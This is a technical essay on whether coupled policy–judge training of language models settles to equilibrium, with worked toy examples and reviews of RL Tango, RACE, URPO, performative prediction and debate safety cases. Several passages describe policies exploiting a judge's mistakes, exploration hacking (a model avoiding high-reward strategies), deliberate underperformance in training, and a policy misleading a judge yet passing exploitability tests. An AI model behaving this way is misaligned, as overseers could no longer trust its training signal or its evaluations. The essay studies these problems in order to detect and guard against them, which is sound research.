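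The pseudocode in *RL Tango* repeats its training loop until convergence, but the experiments used a fixed number of steps. The policy averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks with 200 steps and 49.5% with 300. Most of this difference comes from five additional correct answers on three small competition sets, so it is weak evidence that the policy was still improving. The judge's influence also shrank during training, as the weight of its step-by-step verdicts in the policy's update decayed from 0.1 toward 0.001. The rest of the weight went to a reward for matching the answer key. Late in the run, the policy was learning almost entirely from that key, so the final state depended on the judge mainly through what the policy had learned earlier.

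Shi and colleagues used a more elaborate stopping rule. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and had the current judge compare its responses with the previous policy's on 2,000 prompts. They kept the checkpoint that won most often, and would have ended the process if none had won at least 60% of the time. But the policy had just been trained to score well with this same judge, so a checkpoint that had learned to exploit the judge would also win these comparisons. The rule therefore can't detect the peak of the overoptimisation curve.

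The policy was improving quickly when the main experiment ended. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.1% to 38.4% after the first policy update and to 54.1% after the second. In this benchmark, another model compares the policy's answers with those of a reference model. A further round of training improved both models again. It restarted them from their original weights and used the earlier versions only to generate data.

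Shi and colleagues also offer a theorem that their method converges, assuming exact optimisation and unbiased labels. The proof depends on the judge's average score for ideal responses rising in every round. But the judge's training fits only the differences between scores, so it doesn't ensure that this average rises. Even if the average did rise every round, it might never level off. In their discussion of limitations, they warn that over-optimisation may occur if the iterations continue indefinitely.

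Lu and colleagues first trained URPO for 100 steps on reasoning problems and human preference data, then added open-ended instructions for which the model scored its own answers. They used no KL penalty. They also gradually lowered the learning rate, which would tend to flatten any curve near the end whether or not the model was close to a fixed point. The RewardBench score they highlight, 85.15, comes from a run without the open-ended instructions, so that model never learned from its own scores. A run that included those instructions but left out the reasoning problems scored 84.70, which is better evidence that judging ability can survive when a model learns from its own scores.

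Chen and colleagues' measurements suggest that RACE's training was still changing at step 700, although they describe the rubrics at that step as "at convergence". The standard deviation of scores within a group of answers to the same prompt fell from 0.073 near step 50 to 0.064 near step 700. Bouts of policy training, which end when too many groups have uniformly high scores, shortened from an average of 27 steps in the first half of the run to 21 in the second.

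### What a short run can show

Each of these runs is good evidence about the model it produced. A run can also show that training had not settled, if something important was still changing at the end. It is much harder to tell from a short run that training had settled, or would have settled with more steps.

In the toy game of flattery and penalty, one lap takes 1,000 steps if the steps are small enough. Flattery starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0.31 in a run of 200 steps, which could easily be mistaken for progress toward the fixed point at zero. A run of 500 steps ends at the opposite turning point, where flattery is about −1. The curve looks flat there because flattery changes by only 0.05 over the last 50 steps, but the pair is as far from the fixed point as it was at the start. Slow convergence is also hard to recognise. In the anchored toy game, where the distance to the fixed point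 halves every 139 steps, 37% of the distance would remain after 200 steps.

Chen and colleagues give an example with a real model. They ran an earlier method, EvoLM, in which one model alternates between 50 steps of learning to answer and 50 steps of learning to write rubrics. Between steps 600 and 1,000, the share of prompts for which every answer got the same score rose from 27% to 44%, and the share of rubrics in a valid format fell from 99% to 82%. Anyone who looked only at benchmarks might still have concluded that training had settled, because the average score on five benchmarks was 60.8% at step 500 and 61.0% at step 1,000.

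The two observations may be connected, since the policy learns nothing when all the answers in a group get the same score. Its benchmark scores can level off because the judge has stopped giving useful feedback. In RACE, 95.5% of the groups with identical scores had scores of at least 0.8 out of 1. Every answer in these groups satisfied the rubric, but a stricter one might still have separated good answers from better ones.

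### When the game changes during training

Developers often add data, replace the judge or start another stage of training before the current one settles, and any of these changes can move the fixed point. URPO's results depended on an earlier stage of training. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on general instruction data cut its AlpacaEval score from 41.6 to 14.5, and URPO training then raised it to 42.4. When Lu and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning and applied URPO directly, the score reached 44.8, and the mathematics average was 35.7 instead of 31.8. If URPO training had settled at a single fixed point, the earlier stage would have made no difference. So either training stopped too soon to erase the effects of that stage, or it could settle at more than one fixed point.

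Equilibrium analysis can still be useful if training keeps close to the fixed point as it moves. Suppose that training halves the distance to the current fixed point every h steps. Every T steps, developers change the game in a way that moves the fixed point by a distance J, always in the same direction. After many changes, the distance that remains just before each new one approaches

J / (2^(T/h) − 1).

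If each change moves the fixed point by a distance J and developers wait three half-lives between changes, the policy gets to within J/7 of each fixed point before the next change. If they wait one half-life, it is still J away, and if they wait a third of a half-life, it trails by almost 4J. When the fixed point drifts steadily instead of jumping, the policy trails by about as far as the fixed point moves in 1.4 half-lives. In both cases, the policy stays close to the fixed point only if training adapts faster than the game changes. A forecaster can check this by comparing the half-life with the time between changes, but measuring the half-life requires information about the policy's path during training.

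RACE changes its game often, training the policy for only about 24 steps at a time before the model goes back to learning to write rubrics. In 24 steps, a process with a half-life of 100 steps would cover only about 15% of the distance to its fixed point. RACE leaves policy training when many groups of answers have uniformly high scores. A policy whose answers all get equal scores is at a fixed point of the unanchored loop that Dong and colleagues studied, so RACE is designed to change the game as the policy approaches such a state. A forecast based on the fixed point of any single phase would therefore describe a policy that the method is meant to avoid.

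Fast adaptation isn't enough if training is stuck. Early in Tango's training, most of the policy's solutions were wrong, and the judge quickly learned to label every solution wrong. *RL Tango* describes this as a "trivial but locally stable solution". As the policy improves, that label becomes less accurate, but the judge can't easily move away from it. If it gives the same verdict every time it samples, all the verdicts for a solution get the same reward for correctness, so the algorithm gets no signal favouring another verdict. The researchers prevented the collapse by giving more weight to the judge's verdicts on the less common kind of solution. Without that correction, the judge could have stayed at a fixed point that suited only the untrained policy.

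Undoing a change may not undo its effects either, as with the exploration coefficient in the model of Hwang and Hwang.

It is also hard to predict from a new judge's benchmark scores how well a policy trained with it will perform. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, a conventional reward model scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, a test of how well judges recognise the better response, while judging with RACE's rubrics scored 49.2%. Yet the policy trained with the reward model averaged 63.5% on eight benchmarks, while the one trained with RACE averaged 73.0%. A developer who switched to the reward model for its higher test score would probably have ended up with a worse policy.

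When the policy's own outputs cause the judge to change, the speed of that change also depends on the policy. Each new policy leads to a new judge, which moves the policy's fixed point again. Retraining is sure to settle if every round shrinks the differences between policies by a fixed factor, a condition called contraction. Otherwise the policy and its fixed point may keep moving indefinitely.

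### Can we analyse the stopping rule instead?

A defender of equilibrium analysis can reply that stopping is part of the training method, so we should include it in the analysis. Sometimes this works without knowing the path. If the 60% rule of Shi and colleagues ends a run, we know that no saved checkpoint beat the previous policy on 60% of the test prompts, according to the judge. This guarantee is weak because it covers only the checkpoints from one run and relies on the judge's verdicts. A rule that used an independent measure of accuracy would give a more useful guarantee, although it would cover only what that measure tests.

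A more ambitious version of the reply treats early stopping as an implicit anchor. A policy that stops early hasn't had time to move far from the initial model, much as if a penalty had held it back. For a frozen judge and an idealised policy, the match is exact. Under the unanchored update from earlier, which multiplies each probability by e^(βr(y)) and rescales, the policy after n updates is

p(y) ∝ ref(y) × e^(nβr(y)).

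Stopping after n updates of step size β gives the same policy as training to equilibrium under a KL penalty of strength λ = 1/(nβ). Doubling the number of updates therefore has the same effect as halving the penalty. In this case, equilibrium analysis can describe every stopping point, provided that it uses the right reference policy for the penalty. Real networks fit the formula only roughly.

When the judge also learns, the scores change from one update to the next, and the stopped policy becomes

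p(y) ∝ ref(y) × e^(β(r₁(y) + r₂(y) + … + rₙ(y))),

where r₁ is the judge's score at the first update, r₂ its score at the second, and so on. This is still the resting policy of an anchored problem, but the judge in that problem is the average of every judge that the policy trained against. To calculate it, we need to know the history of the judge.

Suppose the initial model gives a flattering answer and a plain one equally often, and β = 0.1. For 30 updates, the judge scores the flattering answer higher by 1. The odds of flattery grow by a factor of e^3, so the policy flatters about 95% of the time. Developers then correct the judge so that it scores both answers equally. Further training with the corrected judge leaves the policy at 95%. With any KL penalty toward the initial model, the policy would instead settle at flattering half of the time. A mechanism like this could explain why Wolf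 and colleagues' policies often failed to recover from early overoptimisation when their weights were carried over.

In the toy game, the analogy fails for most stopping points. The pair starts at flattery 1 and penalty 0 and moves around a circle. If anchors of any positive strength pull both players toward that start, the resting point has flattery between 0 and 1 and a positive penalty. Choosing the two strengths separately lets us match any stopping point in the first quarter of the lap. For the rest of the lap, flattery, the penalty, or both are negative. No pair of anchors produces these states, so analyzing anchored equilibria cannot predict the policy and judge a developer gets by stopping there.

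## When fixed points are enough, and how to check a finished model

A forecaster can leave the path out of a prediction when something about the training process forces every path to end in an acceptable place. Four conditions do all or part of this work:

- every fixed point that training can reach has the property in question
- both players' updates climb one shared function
- each round of training brings different starting states closer together
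- the judge learns so fast that it stays at its best response.

Training must still run long enough, and the game must stay the same.

### Shared properties and shared potentials

If every reachable fixed point has the property in question, it doesn't matter which one training reaches. In the unanchored loop of Dong and colleagues, for example, the judge gives equal scores to everything the policy produces at every fixed point. But a shared property may not be useful, and you can't tell from equal scores whether the answers are good. Training may also never settle, even when this condition holds. The toy game of flattery and penalty has only one fixed point, so it meets the condition for any property that point has, but the policy and judge still circle forever.

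A potential is a single function that both players' updates increase. It rules out cycling, just as a fixed loss does for a single model. In a game with two numbers, a potential exists if x' responds to y exactly as y' responds to x. In the toy game these responses are −1 and 1, so the game has no potential. Now let y stand for the judge's leniency, and suppose that flattery and leniency encourage each other:

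x' = y − x³

y' = x − y³.

Both responses are now 1, and both updates climb the function xy − x⁴/4 − y⁴/4. With small enough steps, the pair settles even if one player learns faster than the other. With equal learning rates, it settles at x = y = 1 if x + y starts positive, and at x = y = −1 if x + y starts negative. So a potential guarantees that training settles but does not determine where. Self-consistency training also climbs a single function, and its winning answer likewise depends on the starting point.

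### When retraining is a contraction

If every round of training shrinks the distance between any two states by at least some fixed factor, training is a contraction, which rules out both cycling and multiple fixed points. There can't be two fixed points, because a round would leave the distance between them unchanged. Any two runs also get closer together every round, so the starting point eventually stops mattering.

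In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this happens for models that influence the data they later learn from. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely. In each round, the bank deploys a model, collects the resulting data and fits a new model to that data. In coupled training, the judge can take the place of the bank's model, and the outputs of a policy trained against that judge can take the place of the data.

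The result depends on three numbers. Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model's parameters move by one unit. Smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters move by one unit. Strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upward in any direction. If the parameters move by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. In a loss with curvature γ, such a change moves the lowest point by at most εβ/γ. One round therefore multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ, and retraining converges to a single fixed point when

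εβ < γ.

A variant of the toy game illustrates the condition. The judge chooses its penalty y by minimizing ½(y − x)², where x is the policy's current flattery, so it sets y = x. The policy, with an anchor of strength k, then trains against the new penalty until it settles where −y − kx = 0, which means x = −y/k. Here β and γ are both 1 and ε is 1/k, so the condition is k > 1. Each round multiplies the penalty by −1/k, so its sign alternates. Its size halves every round with k = 2, stays the same with k = 1, and doubles with k = 0.5.

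In the same game, small simultaneous steps would converge for any k, even zero, because the policy's response opposes the judge's change. Suppose instead that the response reinforced that change, with x = y/k, and that the policy converged again after every small step by the judge. Then no step size would lead to the fixed point when k is below 1. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that repeated gradient descent can fail, whatever the step sizes, once εβ reaches γ.

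Perdomo and colleagues also show that convergence can fail if any one of the three assumptions is dropped. In one example, the loss is linear in the model's parameter, so it has no curvature. Retraining then switches the parameter between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data respond to it.

A better algorithm may not help beyond this threshold. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximate fixed point is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in general-sum games, for which nobody knows an efficient method. This holds even if the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly. It is a worst-case result, and many particular problems are easy, including the toy game. A developer could strengthen the regularization until the condition holds, but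 Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

Retraining can converge to a bad outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives heads a probability of ½ + θ, and the forecast influences the coin, so that the true chance of heads is ½ + 0.8θ. Refitting the forecast to the observed frequency multiplies θ by 0.8 each round. The forecast converges to ½, where its average squared error is 0.25, the largest of any possible forecast. If the forecaster had called heads certain, heads would have come up 90% of the time and the error would have been 0.10.

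*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a family of problems in which this happens whenever εβ is between γ/2 and γ, a range in which retraining always converges. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the fixed point and the best model are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the upper limit on how fast the loss changes with the data, so the two are close if the data respond weakly enough to the model.

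### Fast judges

If the judge learns much faster than the policy, it finishes responding before the policy changes much. The policy's payoff then depends only on its own behaviour, because that behaviour determines the judge's response. The policy's updates therefore climb a single function, which acts as a potential.

Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria with a Finite Timescale Separation*, prove a local version for zero-sum games. They consider local Stackelberg equilibria with the policy as leader, which are fixed points where the judge is at a strict local best response and the policy can't gain by a small move, even accounting for the judge's response. Each one is stable whenever the judge learns faster than the policy by more than some finite ratio. Other fixed points become unstable at high enough ratios, apart from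 degenerate cases that the theorem excludes.

In the game u² + 2uv + v²/2, from the discussion of equilibria and fixed points, for example, the fixed point at zero attracts training when both players learn equally fast, although it isn't an equilibrium. Training moves away from it once the second player learns more than twice as fast as the first.

In the original toy game, a faster judge doesn't help. If it learns τ times as fast as the policy, the equations become

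x' = −y

y' = τx.

The pair still goes around forever, but completes its laps √τ times as fast. The judge has no best response to settle at, because whenever flattery is above its resting level, a higher penalty always earns the judge more. An anchor of strength k on the judge supplies one:

y' = τ(x − ky).

The judge's best response is now y = x/k. If the judge were always at its best response, the policy would follow x' = −x/k, so flattery would decay at the rate 1/k. This is accurate only when τ is far above 4/k². Below 4/k², the policy and judge spiral inward at the rate τk/2. The table gives the rate at which they approach the fixed point.

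| How many times faster the judge learns | Rate with k = 0.1 | Rate with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 1.01 |
| 400 | 20.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 10.10 | 1.00 |

With a weak anchor, the judge has to be hundreds of times faster than the policy before the simple prediction works. Large steps make a judge overshoot, so developers may have to slow the policy down instead. Up to the 4/k² threshold, slowing the policy reduces the number of laps but doesn't change how many judge updates the pair needs to settle. Beyond the threshold, it delays settling.

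Fiez and Ratliff prove a similar result for GANs. Under their assumptions, penalizing the discriminator's slope makes the equilibrium locally stable at any ratio of learning rates. When they trained image generators, tuning the ratio together with the penalty improved the images. But they note that a discriminator that settles too quickly can stop giving the generator useful information. Tango's judge had this problem early in training, when it learned to call every solution wrong. The stability results are also local, so they apply only if training starts close enough to the fixed point, and Fiez and Ratliff leave open how close that is.

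### Which conditions does large-model training meet?

The usual coupled training of large models probably meets none of these conditions exactly, except in the trivial case of a weak property that all fixed points share.

Strong convexity is the first condition to fail, because a network's loss isn't convex in its weights: very different weights can produce the same behaviour. Even a linear judge would have trouble meeting the condition, because the usual Bradley–Terry loss flattens as the judge becomes confident. Its curvature with respect to the score difference is 0.25 at even odds, 0.10 at a difference of 2 and 0.00005 at a difference of 10. A penalty on large weights would restore some curvature in the linear case.

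The equilibrium policy can also be very sensitive to the scores. Suppose the initial model gives two answers equally often, and the policy trains until it settles under a KL penalty of strength λ. Near even odds, a small increase in one answer's score raises its probability by 1/(4λ) times that increase. This factor is 0.25 when λ = 1 and 2,500 when λ = 0.0001, the value that Wolf and colleagues used. Their training stopped long before the policies could respond this strongly.

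A shared potential exists if both models are rewarded for the same thing, but developers often reward the judge for accuracy and the policy for a high score. The judge also rarely learns faster than the policy. In RACE, for example, the model made 500 updates as a policy and only 200 as a writer of rubrics. Projects that alternate long training phases may bring the judge close to its best response before each policy phase, but the policy then changes a lot before the judge trains again.

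Training that breaks these conditions may still settle, because they are sufficient but not necessary. Developers could test for contraction directly by running a full round of training from each of two slightly different judges, then comparing the resulting judges' scores on the same outputs. If the scores are further apart than the starting judges' scores were, by more than chance variation between runs would explain, the round is not a contraction by that measure. If they are closer together, the round contracted for that pair, but another pair might behave differently.

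### Freezing the judge

Many developers avoid the problem by keeping the judge fixed. The policy's expected score, minus any KL penalty, is then a potential function, so exact gradient updates can't cycle if they are small enough.

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, trained chemistry language models with a frozen judge, for efficiency and "to stabilize the reward landscape". Such models should be able to describe a molecule in words and then recover it from the description, but of two existing models they tested, one recovered the exact molecule 17% of the time and the other 4%. In training, one copy of the model writes the description. The judge, a frozen copy, reads it, and the reward is the log-probability that the judge gives to the original molecule.

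The policy can still exploit a frozen judge's mistakes. Kong and colleagues guard against one kind of exploit by rewarding correct format so heavily that a badly formatted output can't outscore a correctly formatted one.

They also describe an iterative version in which the coupling returns. After the model has learned to write better descriptions, the roles swap. The model practises turning descriptions into molecules, while a frozen copy of the improved model judges whether the original description can be recovered. Each phase has its own potential, but one rewards recovering molecules and the other recovering descriptions. Because both tasks use the same weights, progress in one phase can undo progress in the other. The judge is frozen within each phase, but the sequence of phases is guaranteed to settle only under a further condition, such as contraction.

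### Guarantees for training that never settles

Other guarantees require neither a resting state nor a forecast of the path. For example, low regret makes average strategies approach equilibrium in zero-sum games. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, extend this idea to models that influence their own data, without assuming anything about how the data respond. They prove that if a learner's regret per round goes to zero, a random mixture of all its past models approaches a kind of equilibrium, in which no single model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

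They illustrate this with a problem that has no fixed point. The model is a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared distance between that number and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the model is at most ½, and 0 otherwise. If it is retrained on only the latest outcome, the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Retraining on all outcomes so far, starting from 0, gives 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and so on. The sequence approaches ½, but ½ isn't a fixed point, because a model that stays there always gets the outcome 1. A model picked at random from the sequence gets each outcome about half the time, and no single number has a much lower average loss on those outcomes.

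For gradient descent on a convex loss, Farina and Perdomo show that the expected gap is at most 1.5GD/√T after T rounds, where G is the upper limit on the loss's slope and D is the width of the parameter range. If GD is 1, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after 22,500 rounds. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so this bound doesn't apply to them. The result extends to several learners, including a policy and judge that both have low regret. The mixture then consists of matched pairs, such as the policy and judge from step 100. The result gives no guarantee to a developer who ships only the last policy.

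Buhl and colleagues rely on regret, the agent's total shortfall compared with an aligned system, for the period after deployment, when their debate-trained agent keeps learning. Let c be the largest loss one decision can cause, m the number of decisions between updates, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training signal, regret is at most of order cm√T. If training leaves an error rate of ε′, they add a term of order cε′T.

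Suppose c = 1, m = 10 and ε′ = 0.001, and ignore constant factors. After a million decisions, the two terms are 10,000 and 1,000, which together give a shortfall of 0.011 per decision. After ten billion decisions, the shortfall per decision falls to 0.0011. Continued training can bring the average shortfall close to the error rate, but no further. The argument also assumes that the agent doesn't deliberately underperform in training.

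Another kind of guarantee uses a set of states that training can't leave. If every policy in the set is acceptable, it doesn't matter whether training settles, cycles or stops early. Developers can create such a set by limiting how far the policy may move from the initial model in KL distance and undoing any update that exceeds the limit. Suppose the initial model flatters in 5% of its responses. With a limit of 0.02, no allowed policy can flatter in more than about 10%, whatever the judge rewards. The limit has to be tight, because a policy that always flatters can be as close to the initial model as log 20, or about 3.0, so a limit of 3 would allow it. The usual KL penalty doesn't create such a set, because a high enough score can outweigh it.

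When retraining is a contraction, the set can be much smaller. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if εβ is below γ/2 and each round uses enough data, retraining reaches a small region around the fixed point and, with high probability, stays there. The data they require grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in each data point, so the guarantee is impractical for something as complex as text.

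### Training a new opponent

Developers can also test how far a finished pair is from equilibrium. They freeze the judge, train a new policy against it, and measure how much higher the new policy's payoff is. Then they freeze the original policy, train a new judge against it, and measure the judge's gain. They use the two gains to estimate how exploitable the pair is. Buhl and colleagues propose a test like this for debaters, and UK AISI's research agenda *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists it as a problem to work on.

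Developers have to test both players, as the toy game shows. Suppose flattery, x, and the penalty, y, can each range from −2 to 2, and start at x = 1 and y = 0. The policy is trained to lower the product xy and the judge to raise it. The policy can't change the product while y is zero, so a new policy gains nothing, but a new judge can raise y to 2 and gain 2. At any point, the two possible gains add up to 2(|x| + |y|), which is zero only at the fixed point. Testing both players would therefore show that the pair is far from equilibrium even at the turning points of the cycle, where flattery is hardly changing. Developers can run this test on the finished pair without knowing how training produced it.

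The new player has to have the same payoffs and constraints as the old one. If the original policy was trained with a KL penalty and the new one wasn't, the new policy may score higher only because it was less constrained.

A gain in this test proves that the pair wasn't at an exact equilibrium. If the search finds no gain, a better strategy may still exist, because the new player might be stuck in a poor local optimum or not have trained for long enough. Measurement error matters too. In the earlier prover-estimator debate example, the theorem tolerated gains of only about 2.4 millionths. If payoffs vary between debates with a standard deviation of 0.1, estimating an average payoff with a standard error that small would take about 1.7 billion debates.

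Exploration hacking, where a model avoids strategies that would earn high reward, weakens the test further. A new opponent usually starts as a copy of an existing model, so it may avoid the same strategies. If it does, training never rewards them, and the measured gain stays near zero even though a large gain is available.

Developers can reduce this risk by starting the new opponent from an unrelated model, or by first training it on examples of strategies they suspect it avoids. UK AISI suggests training models to avoid exploring, then using them to study how to prevent it. Developers can also measure how good the search is by planting weaknesses in a model and checking how many the new-opponent test finds. If the test misses most of them, a clean result on a real model means little. If it finds most of them, a clean result is better evidence, although a real weakness might be harder to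 find than a planted one.

Even a perfect exploitability test would measure only whether either player can gain by changing its strategy. If a policy misleads the judge and no available judge could do better against it, neither player can gain, so the pair would pass the test. To conclude that the policy is honest, developers also need an argument that every approximate equilibrium of the game is honest, or an independent check of the policy's answers.

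### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

An average-case guarantee limits how often a policy fails on a specified distribution of prompts, and random testing can provide one. If 3,000 prompts drawn independently from that distribution produce no failures, developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The regret bounds are also average-case guarantees, since they limit the total loss over many decisions.

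A worst-case guarantee means that no allowed prompt leads to a failure, which random testing can't establish. Suppose one prompt in a million makes the policy fail. A test with 100,000 random prompts has a 90% chance of missing every such prompt, while an attacker who tries a million has a 63% chance of finding at least one. An attacker who searches intelligently may need far fewer attempts. Liu and colleagues' theorem gives a worst-case guarantee because it covers every prompt, but it requires an exact equilibrium. A KL limit can also cover every prompt if developers can enforce it on each one separately, but it still allows some bad responses.

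The kind of guarantee a developer needs depends on how much harm one failure can do. Buhl and colleagues restrict their safety case to low-stakes settings, where a few errors can't cause unacceptable harm and further training can correct them. In a high-stakes setting, the first error may cause unacceptable harm before retraining can correct it. They suggest that an agent could generate many candidate actions and apply something like continued training to them before acting on any. They expect this to reduce the risk, but not enough to make the safety case work in high-stakes settings.

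## What theories of the training path can forecast

Filling most of the gaps in the equilibrium argument requires some fact about the training path, such as where training started or how fast it was moving. One reason not to skip equilibria and predict the path directly is that nobody has a general theory for doing so. According to UK AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory*, the field has no concise, predictive theory connecting large-scale patterns in training, such as sudden jumps in capability, to the individual updates.

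More limited theories exist. Some give equations for training against a fixed verifier, some describe training with a few summary variables, and some fit a curve to the early part of a run and extrapolate from it.

### Equations for a fixed verifier

*On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2025) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check marks each response right or wrong. It follows a policy on a single prompt, with p the probability that the policy's response is right. Each possible response has a gradient, the direction of weight change that raises the response's log-probability fastest. The gradient gap is the average of these gradients over right responses minus their average over wrong ones. It equals the gradient of log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of success, so it points in the direction that improves those odds fastest.

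Suppose an update moves the weights a distance η, and let Δ be the component of the gradient gap in the direction of the update. For small steps, the log-odds rise by about ηΔ. Going from 20% to 90% correct takes a rise of 3.58, which is about 360 steps if Δ = 1 and η = 0.01. Suk and Duan prove that the log-odds rise at least half this fast if η is at most 1/(2√L) and

η ≤ Δ / (2(L + 8G²)),

where G is an upper limit on the size of the responses' gradients and L limits how fast those gradients change as the weights move.

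Larger steps can make the policy worse even if every update points in a good direction. Suppose the policy gives the right response 50% of the time, a common wrong one 45% and a rare wrong one 5%. The responses share weights, so an update that favours the right response also affects the others. Say it multiplies the right response's probability by e^η and the rare wrong one's by e^(3η), leaves the common one alone, and then rescales all three. With η = 0.1, success rises to 51.6%. With η = 2, it drops to 15% because the rare wrong response becomes the most likely. Any η above about 0.93 leaves success below the initial 50%. Suk and Duan think real language models are prone to this problem because wrong responses are far more numerous and varied than right ones.

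Suk and Duan also construct a problem on which step sizes between 60Δ/(L + G²) and a further limit lower the success rate at every update until it approaches zero. These steps are at least 540 times the size they prove safe, so the theory is more useful for predicting how the safe step size scales than for calculating its value. The safe size should shrink as responses get longer and as the policy approaches perfect accuracy. GRPO divides by response length, which fits the first rule, but it also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes its step too large near perfect accuracy. Relative to the safe size, the step is three times as large at 90% correct as at 50%, and ten times as large at 99%. Suk and Duan suggest that this may be why training sometimes stalls below 100%.

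In experiments that trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, accuracy rose with the accumulated gradient gap roughly as the theory predicts. But the gap was estimated from the gradients of those same runs, so a developer would have to forecast the gap before using it to forecast accuracy. The theory also predicts only the success rate, which is the reward, and not what the right or wrong responses are like.

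### What breaks when the judge moves

If a learning judge replaces the verifier, p becomes the probability that the judge accepts a response, and it can change even when the policy doesn't. Suppose 60% of the policy's responses are plain and accepted, 30% are flattering and accepted, and the judge rejects the rest. If the judge then learns to reject flattery, p immediately falls from 90% to 60%, and the gradient gap points away from flattering responses it previously pointed towards. Suk and Duan's equations have no term for changes in the judge. A similar threshold for debate would be valuable, and UK AISI lists as an open question whether anyone can derive a learning rate that guarantees convergence to an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy.

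The probability that a response is correct, regardless of the judge's verdict, is easier to forecast. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) relates it to Youden's index, J, which is the share of correct responses the judge accepts minus the share of incorrect responses it accepts. In the paper's model, correct responses come to dominate if J is positive, incorrect ones come to dominate if J is negative, and neither has an advantage if J is zero.

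The unanchored update from earlier, which multiplies each probability by e^(βr(y)), gives a simple version of this. If the score is the judge's average verdict and all wrong responses are equally convincing, each update adds βJ to the log-odds of being right. Suppose β = 0.1 and the policy starts at 50% accuracy. With J at 0.4, it reaches 88% after 50 updates. If its wrong answers then become so convincing that J falls to −0.2, another 100 updates bring it back to 50%. So we can forecast accuracy in coupled training if we can forecast J. This still means predicting something about the path, but J is a single number that a developer can measure during training with a labelled sample.

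*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares this theory with the results of a preregistered experiment. The verifier let some bugs through but separated right responses from wrong ones on average, so J was positive. The theory predicts that wrong responses won't spread under such a verifier, and they didn't in any of three model families. It also predicts that wrong responses will eventually die out. Their share of the reward fell in one family but stayed flat in the other two, and it was also flat in a continuation to twice the length. The theory may be right about the limit, which these runs didn't reach.

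A single number may also not be enough to forecast how training will go. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), researchers gave verifiers systematic errors on a relatively simple task. Learning was slow, stopped at a plateau or collapsed depending on the pattern of errors, and neither the overall error rate nor J predicted the outcome well. A policy can exploit an error that always occurs on the same kind of response much more easily than one that occurs at random. A judge that learns can change its pattern of errors without changing J.

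### Phases and summary variables

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes learning as a tradeoff between accuracy and complexity. It applies to Bayesian learning, where every setting of the weights has a probability that changes as data arrive. A group of similar settings is more probable if it has a lower free energy, which is approximately

nL + λ log n,

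where n is the number of samples, L is the lowest average loss in the group, and λ is the local learning coefficient. This coefficient measures how precisely the weights have to be set. With one weight, w, and a loss of w², the range of weights with a loss below ε has a width proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. For small ε the second range is wider, and the theory counts that solution as simpler.

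Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, while a complex one has a loss of 0.05 and λ = 20. The simple solution is more probable up to about 2,300 samples, after which the complex one becomes more probable. The theory therefore predicts that learning can go through phases, with sudden transitions between them.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends this to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the gap between a policy's expected return and the best possible return. The paper predicted that training would move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, and tested this with an agent looking for cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. At first the agent moved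 up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At the transitions, regret dropped sharply and the estimated λ rose.

Elliott and colleagues forecast the direction of change, but they identified the three policies afterwards, by looking at what the agent did, and the theory didn't give the training step at which each would appear. It also describes an idealized Bayesian learner, so experiments have to show whether gradient descent behaves similarly. Still, it is closer to a theory of behaviour than the equations for RLVR are. A developer who stopped training in the second phase would have an agent that heads for the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. The theory at least gives a reason to expect simple policies of this kind before better ones.

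The theory allows the data to come from a changing policy, which is one of the difficulties of coupled training. But it assumes a fixed regret function, and a judge that learns would change that function during training. UK AISI asks whether summary-variable theories can handle a policy and its experience changing together, and says it knows of no earlier work on this question.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models a policy as first choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Under the paper's assumptions, the more the model's internal features for two questions overlap, the more training on one changes the choice of strategy on the other. If the overlap is 0.5 and training quadruples the odds of one strategy over another on the first question, those odds double on the second. This can improve or worsen performance on the second question, depending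 on whether the favoured strategy works there.

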